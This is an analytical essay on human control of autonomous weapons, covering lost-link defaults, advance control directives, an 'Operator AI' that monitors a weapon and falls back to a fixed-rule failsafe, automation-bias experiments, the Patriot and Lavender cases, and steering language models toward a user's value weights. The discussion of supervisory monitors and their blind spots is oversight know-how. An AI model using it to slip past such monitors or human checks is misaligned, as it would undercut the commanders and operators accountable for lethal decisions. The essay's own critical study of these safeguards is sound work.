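A range such as "between zero and thirty residents" shows uncertainty that a single average leaves out, but it can slow people's decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) cites research suggesting that uncertainty delays decisions and that training beforehand can reduce the delay. It is less clear whether the request should include the program's own recommendation, since people may accept it without enough checking.

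The person may also know things that no sensor can detect, for example from a radio report that a family has moved into the building. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses teams in which a person and a machine see different features of the same case. It finds that the machine that performs best alone may not be the best one to pair with a person. In the paper's model the person hands decisions to the machine, but the result probably also applies when the machine hands decisions to the person. A drone's designers might therefore do better to improve its accuracy on the cases it will decide itself than on those it will refer anyway.

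### When nobody answers

van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why militaries want autonomous weapons: the enemy may jam the radio link, events may move too fast for remote control, and there may be too many machines for the available operators. Each of these also prevents deferral. A weapon that relies on asking a person therefore needs a default action for the very conditions that led the military to choose autonomy.

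The simplest default is to withhold fire. In the convoy case with a hostile vehicle, this means two expected deaths among the crew. It also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, since jamming would stop the drone from firing.

A drone that withdraws when it loses contact cannot hit the residents, but it also stops watching the road, so the crew loses its warning of the next vehicle. Some loitering munitions cannot land safely, so a military would have to choose a place for them to crash.

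If the weapon instead follows earlier instructions, they may be out of date. Suppose a commander authorised strikes beside the building at dawn, when it was empty, and a family took shelter there at nine. A drone that lost its link at eight would receive no report of the family.

Letting the drone act on its own judgement is the most dangerous default for the residents. On the earlier figures, firing at the vehicle causes 1.5 expected deaths among them. That is fewer than the two expected deaths among the crew, but that comparison assumes the drone has correctly identified the vehicle as hostile. If the connection is lost, the drone would be deciding a case that it referred to a person because it had classified it as too hard to decide alone.

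A weapon that fires unless someone objects in time has the same problem, though it is less obvious. If the operator is busy with another drone, the attack goes ahead by default. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a human really controls a weapon when the operator has only a very short time to veto an attack. It calls for guidelines on when operators may override such weapons.

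No default is safest in every situation. Withholding fire does little harm when a drone is hunting trucks far from friendly troops, but more when the drone is a convoy's only protection. The convoy's crew can reduce that harm if they know the default in advance. If the drone warns them that it has lost contact with its operator and will not fire, they can stop, take cover or defend themselves.

### Advance control directives

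Devitt proposes that commanders prepare for lost links with an advance control directive, a signed document that sets out what a weapon may and may not do while nobody can reach it. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and other experts runs the weapon through simulated missions. They slow down fast engagements so that people can consider each decision, and speed up long, uneventful patrols so that people stay alert.
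2. The team decides which actions the weapon may take and what conditions must hold first.
3. A commander signs the directive and accepts responsibility for it.
4. During the mission, the weapon compares its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and acts within its limits.
5. When the link returns, the weapon sends its records, and planners use them to improve the next directive.

The document would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the applicable law. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. Devitt leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to each state.

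A directive for the convoy drone might permit it to fire without a link only at a vehicle that has already shot at the convoy, and only on the stretch of road with no buildings within 300 metres. Anywhere else, it would warn the crew and keep filming. The directive would forbid the strike beside the inhabited building, and the commander would have accepted the risk to the crew beforehand. Devitt stresses that commanders are responsible for such inaction too, and asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help civilians on a stranded boat.

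The main benefit is that a commander can spend days on a question that an operator would have to answer in seconds. The disadvantage is that the commander knows less about the actual situation, which van Diggelen and colleagues point out is true of all control exercised in advance. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving last-minute adjustments to people in real time, but people can't make those adjustments when the link is down.

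The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped in some settings, such as with dementia patients, but that much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover what later happens. Devitt replies that a machine's functions can be limited to those that people are able to plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind or depart from its authorised actions. This reply is reasonable for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, but weaker for a drone above a town, where the number of possible situations depends on the people below and not on the drone's functions.

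The two cases also differ morally, because a patient mostly accepts risks to their own body, while a commander who signs a directive accepts risks for residents who have no say in it. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk, and answers that they may face legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not mean the residents have consented.

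A directive also cannot correct the weapon's perception. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the enemy has set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. A drone could obey its directive and still attack the wrong thing. The vaguer the instruction, the more the machine has to decide. Someone who aims a torpedo at a particular ship has already chosen the target, but an unmanned vessel ordered to "neutralise threats" must decide what counts as a threat.

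### A program that imitates the operator

Feldman and colleagues propose a second program, which they call an Operator AI, to supervise the weapon if the link to its human operators fails, until they return. It would learn to imitate the decisions human operators make in simulations and live training. While the link works, it would only monitor the weapon and alert the operators to behaviour that seems to break the rules of engagement.

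The proposal is a concept without test results. One weakness of imitation is that a high overall rate of agreement with the operators can hide poor performance on the hard decisions, which are the ones that need a person. Suppose the program observes 1,000 decisions, of which 980 are easy and 20 are hard. If it copies every easy decision but gets half of the hard ones wrong, it still agrees with the operators 99% of the time.

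The program would also copy the operators' mistakes, and it could not copy decisions that depended on information it never received. If an operator refused a strike because of a phone call about a wedding, its training data would include only a refused strike on an ordinary truck. Jamming makes this worse, since an enemy who can cut the link may also use decoys or tactics that never appeared in training.

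Feldman and colleagues recognise that such a program may drift from its original task. They add a failsafe, ordinary software with fixed rules that takes over if the AI behaves oddly or has run too long without supervision. If the information is ambiguous or conflicting, the failsafe may order the weapon to withdraw. The Operator AI would handle the clearer cases, but many of the ambiguous ones would end in withdrawal. In the convoy example, the crew would lose its protection just when the drone could not tell who was approaching.

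## Do people decide well when the machine hands over?

Deferral improves a decision only if the operator decides better than the weapon would have. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on officer cadets, and from two wars in which people approved attacks on targets that software had identified. In the experiments, people paid little attention to a machine's labels when they were confident in what they saw, although they were often wrong. They were easier to sway on moral questions.

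### Moral advice from a robot or a person

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. They spent three months of a strategy course in a simulated command centre, working with an adviser that gathered intelligence and helped validate targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living to the reverse. Sacrificing the civilians led to the fewest total deaths. Each cadet chose three times: without advice, after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

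After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. The other 14 may simply have followed the latest advice, though the researchers describe them as having integrated the advice into a lasting new position. Of the 20 cadets in the whole study whose final choice differed from their first, 19 had moved towards protecting civilians, which was the adviser's final recommendation.

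After the first advice, cadets changed their choice about equally often whether their adviser was a robot (20 of 41, or 49%) or a human (10 of 21, or 48%). The groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Cadets with a robot adviser were more likely to question its moral authority. One wrote that it was a computer program and "does not know moral correctness". Very few cadets in either group said they were simply following the adviser. Instead, they cited the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians, so operators may sincerely present a recommendation as their own reasoning.

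All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, which makes the second shift hard to interpret. It may have happened because most cadets already leaned towards protecting civilians, or because people tend to follow whatever advice they heard last. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would have distinguished between these explanations. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so it doesn't show how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The advice came as written text, and one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was.

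The recommendations contained no new facts about the dilemma. If an ethics program changed its choice this easily, engineers would call the outcome unstable. The cadets' changes are easier to justify, because advice can draw attention to something a person has overlooked. But someone who had weighed both considerations at the start would have had little reason to change their choice twice.

### Shoot or hold fire

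In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of machine input. They asked trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. The trainees could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a stranger approached with a rifle or a camera, and in others with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels like those of the Australian tool Athena AI. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none.

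In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels did not significantly affect whether decisions were correct. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. The labels again had no significant effect, but the share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%. The blurring may not explain the whole fall, because the second group had fewer third-year students and fewer people who had taken the academy's military ethics course.

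The study could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points from the labels in the second group, which made only 324 decisions, about 108 for each type of label. The cadets thought the labels mattered more in the blurred footage, where they said that 45% of the wrong labels had made their decisions worse.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by the same team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), suggests why the labels had so little influence. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own senses over an unfamiliar tool. Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. The team concludes that under-reliance on AI may be a risk as well as over-reliance.

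### How often the cadets shot unarmed people

The Australian paper contradicts itself about the kind of mistake the cadets made. According to its text, the cadets were correct more often when they should have held fire (96.1% in the clear footage) than when they should have fired (68.9%). The researchers infer that the cadets hesitated to fire.

Their statistical model supports the opposite conclusion. It estimates that 94% of cadets decided correctly in the clear footage when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle. When the stranger held a camera instead, it estimates that only 32% decided correctly in the clear footage and 20% in the blurred footage, which means that most cadets shot the person with the camera. These estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but by the same model, correct labels would have raised the 32% only to about 35%.

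The text probably gives these percentages by the correct action when they were calculated by the action the cadets took. About half the clips showed an unarmed stranger, so if the text were right, the overall share of correct decisions in the clear footage would be about 82.5%, the average of 96.1% and 68.9%. The paper reports 77.6%. The numbers fit if 68.9% of decisions to shoot and 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct. The chart's caption supports this reading because it describes the results as sorted by the cadets' decision.

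On that reading, one can work out how often the cadets made each mistake:

| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions overall | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Shots that were correct | 68.9% | 62.8% |
| Decisions to hold fire that were correct | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Unarmed strangers shot (calculated) | 41% | 52% |
| Armed strangers not shot (calculated) | 3% | 8% |

The calculated rates for unarmed strangers closely match the statistical model. The cadets were therefore much more likely to shoot someone harmless than to fail to shoot an attacker.

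Much of the error came from the camera, which the researchers deliberately chose for its unusual shape because soldiers also meet unfamiliar objects in war. When the object was a phone, the model estimates that 86% of cadets decided correctly with clear footage and 74% with blurred footage. Error rates would probably be lower with an ordinary camera, but the cadets were highly confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

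### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

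People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after an AI's advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder or when they had done badly in the practice rounds.

These rates include changes made on correct advice, so they do not measure automation bias directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates changes to a wrong answer from changes to a right one. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only the rounds with wrong advice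 are counted, the estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Training may explain the cadets' behaviour, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't prove it, because the public took the test three years earlier and the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft to begin with. The 8% and 18% estimates do adjust for the difference in recognition skill.

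Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably far too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, which is about the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine). It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

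### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News reports that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. In the same campaign, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. That design suited heavy missile attacks, when nobody has time to examine each target. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

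This looks like automation bias, but the crews had little to check the software against. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Aerospace Daily & Defense Report notes that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the battery crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Even a more sceptical crew might not have recognised the aircraft as friendly. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes of the shootdowns as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

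The military could have prevented the deaths by acting on what it knew before the battle. American and British forces controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, made this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* and said that a weapon that could not tell aircraft from missiles needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. Commanders could have written such a rule in advance more easily than a crew could work out the odds in a minute.

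People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues recount that when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. It reportedly required people to judge a very large number of its suggestions, as operators might have to if many drones deferred to them. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since it does not carry out attacks.

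The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that officers often served as a "rubber stamp". According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Fortune (2024) adds that the target list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point, and that Israeli intelligence reportedly knew the system was only 90% accurate. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

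If those figures are right, and the error rate applies to the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking each person's sex would remove women from the list but not civilian men. A military might be tempted to rush because one analyst could get through the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, but would need about 6,200 hours at ten minutes per person.

Israel disputes this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the military's reply that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. The Conversation reports that the military also says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. This requirement does not show how carefully analysts followed it. Records of how long they spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be better evidence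 than either side's description.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem would be a low standard of proof rather than automation bias. An analyst who applied that standard carefully would still approve many civilians as targets, and better training would not change that.

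### What a platoon leader's judgement added

Human judgement can also fail when no machine is involved. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. After 20 hours of fighting, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

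The reports all agreed, but they may not have been independent. The snipers and the machine-gunners were looking at the same mountainside, and the radio messages may have led all of them to expect the enemy. A second program that uses the same camera as the first has a similar weakness.

Ramos nevertheless argues that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour, context and social cues. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. He also thinks AI might have helped him that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

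His story supports that last suggestion better than it supports his main argument. It shows an experienced leader with good equipment making a grave mistake, but not whether a machine would have done better or worse. The mistake was also about who was in a particular place, and sensors can help with that kind of question. His argument about the child concerns intent, where a person's understanding of other people matters more. After the mistake, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself. A machine cannot take responsibility in that way, although who is legally responsible for an autonomous attack is a separate question.

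A person's doubts have also prevented disasters. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not pass it on. Keating argues that militaries cannot count on every operator to act as Petrov did.

### Why the findings differ

The Australian cadets ignored the machine, while many of the American cadets followed their adviser, most likely because the two groups received different kinds of advice. People can check the label "rifle" against what they see, but they can't check a recommendation to minimise total deaths in this way, because it concerns which consideration should come first.

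How well people can see the target for themselves also matters. A gunner watching a clear video has a reason to disregard a label, but a Patriot crew saw the aircraft only through its instruments. Horowitz and Kahn found that people rely more on advice when the task is hard, which fits this pattern. The Australian experiment doesn't confirm it, because the labels had no significant effect when the video was blurred. However, the group that saw the blurred video was small, and the cadets could still see something.

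The groups also had different reasons to trust or doubt the machine. The Australian researchers warned their cadets about errors and then showed them some. The US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their software. The American cadets had worked with their adviser for three months, though the study did not test whether a new adviser would have had less influence.

Finally, nobody's life depended on the answers in the experiments. Several Australian cadets found the clips too slow to feel urgent, and the strangers' behaviour in them was obviously hostile or harmless. In combat, an operator may be tired, afraid and responsible for friends who are under fire. These pressures could make people rely on the machine more, as the Patriot crews may have done, or less, like the crew of the *Vincennes*, and the experiments cannot show which is more common.

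### What this means for deferral

When the facts are unclear, asking a person may add little. Suppose the convoy drone is in the district where its reading gives a 50% chance that the vehicle is military. It sends blurred video to an operator who makes mistakes as often as the Australian cadets did with blurred footage, when they approved 92% of lawful targets and 52% of unlawful ones. If the operator approves the strike, the probability that the vehicle is military rises only to 64%. The drone would then fire with a human approval on record, despite a more than one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

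Those error rates come from 27 cadets using an unusual camera, so they can't be used to predict how trained operators would perform. But if real operators were this unreliable, the drone would have even less reason to ask them than in the earlier example, where the operator wrongly approved only 5% of unlawful targets. A second camera angle or a call to a patrol near the building would help more than having another person look at the same image. The operator's confidence would be a poor guide to whether that extra information was needed.

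When the facts are clear but principles conflict, the main danger is that the way the machine presents the choice determines the operator's answer. In the farmyard case, an operator may decide differently if the drone recommends saving the twelve villagers than if it first mentions the four farm workers. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends presenting competing values together instead of one after the other. Designers could also ask operators to record a judgement before they see any recommendation. Investigators could then see whether the operator changed that judgement after seeing the machine's advice, though recording it would not make it right.

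The pace of the requests matters as much as their wording. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an operator has 20 seconds for each target and almost never refuses one, the military should not assume that the operator is really making the decision.

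Some human judgement is therefore more useful before the weapon is activated. A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole process of an engagement, instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation. The Patriot case supports this, because commanders knew before the battle that almost all aircraft would be friendly.

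## Can a machine adjust its value weights to the situation?

A commander who sets the value weights before a mission cannot foresee every situation. A weight on civilian safety that suits a desert patrol may seem wrong once the patrol enters a town. With adaptive weighting, the machine changes these weights itself.

However, a new situation doesn't always require new weights. In the earlier convoy example, firing at the hostile vehicle causes 1.5 expected deaths among the residents, while holding fire causes two among the crew. If the vehicle becomes twice as likely to kill the crew, the expected deaths from holding fire rise to four, so the score already reflects the greater danger. A machine that also doubled the weight on the crew's lives would count the same danger twice. New weights make sense only if the relative importance of the values has changed, and it isn't obvious what data a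 machine could use to detect that.

### Weights from variation in a simulation

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, from the University of New South Wales in Canberra, proposes using a statistical formula to set the weight of each value. A commander may want to compare thousands of simulated battles, far too many for a person to assess one by one. People would decide beforehand how to measure each value and would choose among the best options afterwards. The researchers suggest that a weapon could also use the method by itself, by simulating many outcomes, deriving weights from them and then deciding whether to fire.

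Their example is an autonomous weapon that meets a light enemy armoured formation while on patrol. It has two attributes, force protection and proportionality, and each gets a utility, a score for how well things turn out. A high utility for force protection favours engaging, and a high utility for proportionality means engaging is more acceptable. The researchers compare two scenarios to find out which suits the weapon better. Force protection is more prominent in Scenario 1, and Scenario 2 has ethically more complex situations. As in the Korean model with its 38 scenarios, the researchers used random numbers in place of battles, with 300 draws for each combination of scenario and attribute.

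| Attribute and scenario | Mean utility | Variance | Share of the attribute's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection in Scenario 1 | 15 | 7.0 | 0.74 |
| Force protection in Scenario 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| Proportionality in Scenario 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Proportionality in Scenario 2 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The weights depend on the variances. For each attribute, the researchers work out what share of its total variance falls in each scenario, which gives the last column. They then propose three formulas:

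- The *entropy formula* measures how evenly an attribute's variance is spread: E = −sum of (share × log share).
- The *expert formula* measures how far the shares differ from those an expert predicted: D = sum of (share × log (share ÷ predicted share)). D is zero if the prediction is exactly right.
- The *difference formula* combines the entropies: G = E − sum over the other attributes of (1 − their E).

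In each case, an attribute's weight is its result divided by the total for all attributes. The weapon's score in a scenario is the weighted sum of the mean utilities.

| Formula | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

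If *w* is the weight on force protection, Scenario 1 scores 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 11*w*, and Scenario 2 scores 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 2*w*. The preference changes where the two scores are equal, which is when *w* is 6/13, about 0.46. The entropy and difference formulas put the weight just above that point, and the expert formula puts it far below. The researchers conclude from this disagreement that human judgement matters. But their results give a commander no reason to prefer one formula over another, and each formula has a serious fault.

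### What is wrong with the formulas

The difference formula always gives equal weights. If E₁ is the entropy of force protection and E₂ is that of proportionality, the result for force protection is E₁ − (1 − E₂) and the result for proportionality is E₂ − (1 − E₁). Both equal E₁ + E₂ − 1, so each attribute gets half the weight whatever the simulation produced. The weights are also equal with more attributes, so ten would get 0.1 each. The researchers' verbal description gives a slightly different formula, which subtracts the average entropy of the other attributes. That version fails too, because its results always add up to zero and so can't be divided by their total to get weights.

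The expert formula gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 by comparing two tiny divergences, 0.0193 for proportionality and 0.0014 for force protection. The expert's predictions were therefore close for both. For proportionality, the expert predicted shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and the simulation gave 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert had predicted 0.17 and 0.83, the weight on force protection would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.07, and Scenario 1 would have won. With a perfect prediction, proportionality would have had no weight, and it is hard to see why a value should count for nothing because an expert understands how it varies.

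The entropy formula contradicts the idea behind it. The researchers argue that an attribute deserves little weight if it varies about equally under every option, because it then does little to distinguish them. But entropy is highest when the variance is spread equally. Proportionality's variance is split less evenly than force protection's, so by this argument it should get more weight, but it gets less. One minus the entropy (with logarithms to base 2) would fit the argument better. Force protection would then have a weight of 0.38, and Scenario 2 would win.

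The entropy formula gives no answer in the convoy case. The number of crew deaths varies only if the drone holds fire, and the number of resident deaths only if it fires. All the variance of each attribute therefore falls under one option, so both entropies are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Why variation is not moral importance

Even with better formulas, a deeper problem would remain, because a low weight can hide a reason to reject every option. The researchers reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should count for less. That is sensible for ranking attacks. If every available attack would kill about forty civilians, the death toll cannot help a commander choose among them, but it could still be a decisive reason to reject them all.

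The variation also depends on which situations the simulation contains. Adding a thousand runs in an empty desert would change how much civilian harm varies, and therefore its weight, though civilians would matter as much as before. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, found that the standard entropy method cannot correctly reflect how important a criterion is. One reason is that many zeros in the data can give a criterion a huge weight even when it barely distinguishes the options. Civilian deaths might well be zero in most simulated runs. The Canberra method uses variances instead of raw scores, so it may not have this exact fault.

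The Canberra researchers anticipate the objection. They accept that their weights are not the same as a person's view of what matters, but reply that human judgement comes in earlier, when a decision-maker approves each measure before the simulation and makes sure that its range reflects its importance. The expert's predictions add a second human input.

The reply is partly fair, but it means that the moral judgement is made in choosing the scales rather than the weights. If the decision-maker halves every utility for force protection, the shares of variance stay the same, and so do all the weights. However, the tipping point moves from 0.46 to 0.63, and Scenario 2 now wins under all three formulas. The same problem of a common scale affects expected choiceworthiness. The paper makes it worse by defining utilities from 0 to 1, which leaves little room for the range to express importance,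 and then using values from 4 to 15 in its example. A commander who wants civilian safety to count twice as much would do better to write down a weight of two, where others can see it.

### Steering a model towards a person's values

A second approach takes the values from a person. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment, which measures how a trusted person decides and sets a machine to decide in the same way. DARPA (2022) explained that when there is no single right answer, two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the programme also aims to produce a numerical alignment score that people can use to judge how far to trust the machine. The first test case was battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

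*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the software company Kitware built for the programme. The user picks a value and a high or low setting for it. The system turns this into a written instruction and gives it to a language model along with the scenario and a fixed list of choices. The model must write out its reasoning before it chooses. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without an instruction, the model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers told it to give high priority to "moral desert", the idea that people who behave well deserve better treatment, it chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief first.

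The tests covered six values, including fairness, risk aversion and saving the most people. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the model made the choice closest to the requested setting.

| Language model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |

A model that ignores the setting scores about 50%, because the tests set each value both high and low, and the same answer can be right for only one of them. A score of 75% is halfway between ignoring the setting and following it perfectly. Kaleido, a model designed to judge whether an action supports a value, did better, and its largest version scored 82.6%. But Kaleido got only half the fairness cases right, no better than a model that ignores the setting.

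These percentages are rough. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original 62 triage scenarios contained frequent errors, and replaces those scenarios with 200 corrected ones. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it matched 88% of the high settings in the new set but only 22% of the low ones. It leaned towards high fairness and similar values whatever the user wanted.

Chen and colleagues reduced this bias with a method that literally adapts weights. The model lists the factors that matter in the scenario, gives each factor a weight for each action, drops the trivial ones and adds up the rest. With this method, GPT-4o matched 90.5% of the high settings and 68% of the low ones. But because the weights can differ between actions, the same civilian death could count for less in the score for a strike than in the score for an alternative. Szabo and Modgil's method of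 adjusting credences separately for each option creates a similar danger.

### Several values at once

ALIGN handles one value at a time, but a weapon would need to balance several. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also from Kitware, tested this on everyday moral questions with six values, such as care, loyalty and authority. A language model scored each answer on each value, and an ordinary program then picked the answer whose scores were closest to the user's target. The best accuracy on these questions, averaged over targets with one to six values, was 58.9%, while guessing would get roughly half right. Using a much larger language model raised accuracy only slightly.

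Separating the scores from the choice lets people inspect the scores, and lets the program match them to a new target without running the language model again. But choosing the *closest* match would be a bad rule for a weapon. Suppose a commander sets targets of 0.9 for mission success and 0.7 for civilian safety. One attack scores exactly 0.9 and 0.7, and another scores 0.9 and 1.0. The program would choose the first, because it treats the extra safety as a departure from the target.

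More recent models follow a simple trade-off much better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how many times worse it was to miss a medical emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. They separately asked for the probability of an emergency in each case, then used the two sets of answers to work out the ratio each model had actually applied.

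GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, even with little reasoning. DeepSeek's models also followed it closely when they reasoned first, but they and GPT-5-mini barely adjusted when they answered without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. When the researchers stated no ratio, each model applied its own default, which also varied with how much the model reasoned.

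A weapon could be dangerous if its model adjusted its value weights in the right direction but not far enough. If a wrongful strike is 100 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the target is lawful is above 100/101, or about 0.99. If the model behaved as though a wrongful strike were only 20 times as bad, it would fire above about 0.95. Its operators might not notice the error, because the instruction would be correct and the model's behaviour would have changed in the right direction.

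### Why triage is not targeting

A medic who chooses the wrong patient still treats someone who needs help, but a weapon that makes the wrong choice kills someone it should have spared. A triage test also supplies the patients' injuries and the available choices, while a weapon has to discover the facts and its options, and people may disguise themselves to mislead it. Ravichandran and colleagues say it is unclear whether the values they used carry over to other fields, and they did not test whether steering leads to better medical results.

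The programme's main evidence concerns trust. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They rated a machine as more trustworthy when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a machine steered towards their values or an unsteered one, they chose the steered one 85% of the time.

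One of the four values in that study was how strongly a medic favours patients from their own unit. The First Geneva Convention lets medics set priorities among wounded soldiers only for urgent medical reasons. A machine that copied a medic's loyalty to the unit could therefore break the law even if it were well aligned and trusted. So could a drone that copied an officer who cared little about foreign civilians. Adams and colleagues warn that people could use such methods to steer models towards malicious ends.

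The work is continuing, but the published plans concern medicine and computer security, not weapons. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, ran triage trials with DARPA in October 2025 to explore whether AI could match individual medics. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase is about cybersecurity and DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to the machine, up from 60% in the first phase. This target rewards increasing people's trust in the machine, even if that trust is undeserved.

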